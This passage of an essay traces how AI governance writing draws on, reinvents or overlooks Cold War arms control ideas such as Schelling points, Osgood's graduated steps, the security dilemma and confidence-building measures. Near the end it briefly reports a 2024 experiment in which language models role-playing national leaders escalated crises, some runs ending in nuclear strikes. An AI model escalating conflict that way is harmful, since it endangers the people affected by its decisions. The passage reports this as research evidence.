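| Zwetsloot, 2018 | Schelling, Halperin, Jervis, Adler, Coe and Vaynman |
| Hatz, 2025 | Recent scholars such as Lamberth and Scharre, but not Schelling, Halperin, Osgood or Adler |
| Fujimoto and Benz, 2026 | Schelling, and recent work on confidence-building measures |
| Gan, 2026 | Schelling, Halperin, Coe and Vaynman |

(The paper by Fujimoto and Benz (2026), *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argues for closer work between AI researchers and diplomats.)

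In this small sample, citation varies more with the kind of writer than with the year. Philosophers and a blogger thinking about superintelligence wrote the two texts that cite nobody, while political scientists, an economist and researchers at an American national laboratory wrote the others.

Two other well-known works borrow openly from other parts of nuclear history. Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 study is about the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have owned all dangerous nuclear facilities. The plan failed 14 years before Schelling and Halperin met their colleagues in the summer of 1960, and it was closer to disarmament than to their kind of arms control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adapts mutual assured destruction, a theory of deterrence.

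Amodei's two essays on pacing use links instead of a reference list and address the general public, so a missing name in them would prove little. Amodei describes his company's long-standing aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. The idea comes more from business than from diplomacy. It assumes that customers, recruits or regulators will reward the careful company, whereas the superpowers had no similar groups to reward them for being careful.

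### A review of 43 works

Hatz's 2025 review is the best evidence of how far the arms control literature has been developed for AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined AI with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace", then followed up their references. The 43 works that qualified were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. Hatz excluded works that only mentioned the nuclear comparison, made no recommendations, or simply argued for extending existing law to AI weapons.

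The works fall into four groups: the first years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Early studies mostly looked at the 1940s, when scientists such as Leo Szilard tried to keep fission research secret. More recent ones look at treaties, inspection and the regulation of power stations.

The most popular model by far is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Hatz names ten works that discuss it as a model for AI, though many conclude that it would not transfer well. Five consider treaties on military AI, and only three discuss norms, transparency, confidence-building measures and the role of experts. Hatz does not discuss hotlines, tacit bargaining or Osgood's method. The field has therefore spent more effort on the formal institutions of nuclear control than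 on the informal methods that the theorists of 1960 found most interesting.

Several of the works develop ideas instead of just mentioning them. Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing. He found that sharing complex devices took considerable trust, because each side had to reveal sensitive information. This bears on proposals to give rivals the AI equivalent of the coded locks on nuclear warheads. Toby Ord used Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that a leading AI developer couldn't count on secrecy to give it time for final safety work. Cullen O'Keefe modelled a "Chips for Peace" plan on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. States that accept the rules would share the benefits, and the rest would face restricted supplies.

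These examples refute the claim that AI researchers ignored nuclear history altogether. They don't show how common such work is, because Hatz looked for papers that use the comparison and did not count those that could have used it but didn't. The figure of 43 is also probably too low, because Hatz's references omit the 2023 workshop report on confidence-building measures, one of the clearest cases of borrowing from the Cold War. "Confidence-building" is not among Hatz's example search terms.

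### What happened to particular ideas

"Schelling point" is the term from this tradition that AI safety forums use most freely. Alexander writes in the Moloch essay that Las Vegas exists partly because of Schelling points, without explaining the term. He presumably means that casinos and gamblers go there because each expects the others to.

In looser forum usage, a Schelling point can be any popular conference, website or default choice. This keeps the idea of mutual expectation but loses the conflict, though Schelling was chiefly interested in rivals who want different outcomes. It also leaves out the problem that matters most for AI limits, which is that a focal point can favour one side.

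Alexander had come closer to the original in 2012, in an essay on "Schelling fences". In it, Gandhi is offered a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him one percent more willing to commit murder. Each pill seems worth taking, but after a few, Gandhi would no longer mind taking the rest. He does better to pick a conspicuous stopping point in advance and commit to it. This is Schelling's argument about the first nuclear bomb in Korea, applied to one person's bargain with his future self. The term is clearly borrowed, since it carries Schelling's name.

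AI safety writing probably reinvented the promise to pause if others do. Anthropic's conditional promise of February 2026 works the same way as Eisenhower's 1958 offer to stop nuclear tests, but the company explained it using a term from economics, the collective action problem. That explanation is correct but incomplete. The history of the test moratorium also raises a question that the new policy leaves open, which is how to prepare for a rival that stops and then resumes without warning.

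AI safety writing shows fewer signs of Osgood's influence. He appears neither in Hatz's references nor in the parts of Zwetsloot's syllabus on signalling, reassurance and arms control, although the syllabus includes Andrew Kydd's later work on threats and assurances. Lifland favours an American pause, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and as in Osgood's method, the stronger side would move first without a deal. His plan therefore reinvents Osgood's opening move, but it has no clear counterpart to the graduated series of small steps, the most distinctive part of GRIT. Lifland proposes one large step at the start, with no rule for enlarging it when the rival responds.

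AI safety writers have also taken up preventive war, which Jervis thought the classic arms controllers had neglected. A research agenda on conflict and advanced AI from the Effective Altruism Foundation explains why such a war can happen even when both sides have complete information and could divide what they are fighting over. The rising state can't bind itself not to use its future strength, so the declining one may prefer to fight now. Political scientists worked out this commitment problem after the Cold War, and Zwetsloot had assigned an article on it. On preventive war, their work was a better source for AI researchers to borrow from than the classic arms control theory they are accused of ignoring.

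### The critics' charge

Critics of AI companies complain more that the companies overlook ideas than that they fail to cite sources. In a 19,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei recommends that democracies form an "entente" to stay ahead of autocracies. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that "he doesn't talk at all about the important concept of the 'security dilemma'". It argues that arming against China would make America look aggressive to China and help create the threat America fears. It also notes that the word "entente" recalls the alliances that turned a local crisis into the First World War.

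The NonZero Newsletter argues more broadly that the atomic age produced "lots of creative and even enlightened thinking" about security, while the age of AI seems to be having roughly the opposite effect. It criticizes the American foreign policy establishment for this, not AI safety researchers.

The first complaint is partly fair. Current Affairs usefully distinguishes an autocratic country from an aggressive one, since a government can repress its own people without threatening anyone else's. Amodei's argument needs evidence that China is aggressive, and a description of its surveillance state doesn't supply it. But mentioning the security dilemma would not by itself have changed his conclusion. In a chapter that Zwetsloot assigned, Jervis showed that the right policy depends on the rival's aims. Concessions calm a frightened rival and encourage an aggressive one, while threats do the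 reverse. Someone who knew this could still call for military superiority if he thought China aggressive. Current Affairs assumes that China is far more trustworthy than the United States, but it too gives little evidence about what Chinese leaders intend to do with AI.

The second complaint does not account for how long Cold War arms control theory took to develop. Fifteen years passed between Hiroshima and the summer of 1960, and the first proposals, including the Baruch Plan, failed. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and researchers were already teaching courses on AI and arms control four years earlier.

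Reinvention is also often harmless. An engineer who works out for himself that two sides should exchange warnings has still had a good idea, and a government can open a hotline without knowing who first recommended one. Reinvention does harm when people recover only part of an idea and miss the part that came from experience. For example, a writer who derives conditional pauses from a payoff table will not learn from it that the Soviet Union ended a moratorium on nuclear testing in 1961 with a new series of tests.

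### What experts did in the 1960s

Whether the distance between AI researchers and arms controllers matters depends on how ideas get into policy. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), which is also on Zwetsloot's reading list, studies how ideas about nuclear arms control got there. Because no nuclear war had happened, leaders relied on theories about what one would be like and how to limit it. A fairly small group of American scientists and strategists supplied these theories. In Adler's account, the group gained influence less by publishing than by entering government and persuading colleagues there, and later by taking the ideas to the Soviets.

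The timing supports this. By 1961, a year after the scholars met, Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, was Kennedy's science adviser, and John McNaughton, a law professor from the Harvard circle, was working on arms control at the Pentagon. American and Soviet scientists also discussed the subject at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings that began in 1957. When McNamara tried in June 1967 to persuade Kosygin that missile defences made both countries less safe, Kosygin was indignant, because defending one's own people seemed obviously right. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the treaty limiting them. It also had practical reasons to sign, including the cost of such defences and fear of American technology, so the persuasion may have mattered less than Adler thinks.

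The first part of this pattern has recurred in AI. Of the four people Zwetsloot thanked for advice in 2018, Miles Brundage and Jade Leung joined OpenAI and Dafoe joined Google DeepMind. Leung later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Companies and at least one government have therefore employed people who knew the Cold War literature, so a chief executive whose essay ignores it probably didn't lack access to it.

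The best-known proposals of 2026, unlike those of 1960, came from the head of a company, Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. The scholars of 1960 had interests of their own, since several had worked for the RAND Corporation, which the US Air Force funded. But they did not own the missiles, and a rival government had less reason to dismiss their ideas as a sales strategy.

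Fujimoto and Benz want diplomats and technical experts to work more closely together. Their best example comes from the INF Treaty, under which inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from the outside. Experts built a detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons their different warheads gave off. This required physicists to design the detector and diplomats to explain which distinction the treaty needed.

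AI has nothing as reliable yet. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for looking inside a model don't give results that all experts would accept. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in a simulated crisis. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models are now very old, but a negotiator trying to limit such systems would still need an AI researcher to say what inspectors should test.

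Their own paper cites Schelling but omits much of his thinking on arms control. It defines arms control for military AI as diplomatic frameworks that limit the technology, and gives mutual assured AI malfunction as a prominent example, although that scheme is mainly deterrence, which needs no diplomacy. The paper also treats confidence-building measures as separate from traditional arms control, whereas Schelling and Halperin's 1961 definition includes them. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI but not for confidence-building, though under the 1961 definition governments that begin confidence-building have already begun arms control.

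The largest gap may be with China. In Adler's account, arms control depended on Soviet experts who understood the American theory and could argue for it in Moscow, and that took most of a decade. Zwetsloot admitted in 2018 that the syllabus was "heavily skewed towards a Western perspective", and Hatz searched only for works in English. Chinese and Western scientists have met to discuss red lines, much as the Pugwash scientists did, but agreeing on which acts to forbid falls short of sharing a theory of why a rival's restraint would make one's own country safer.
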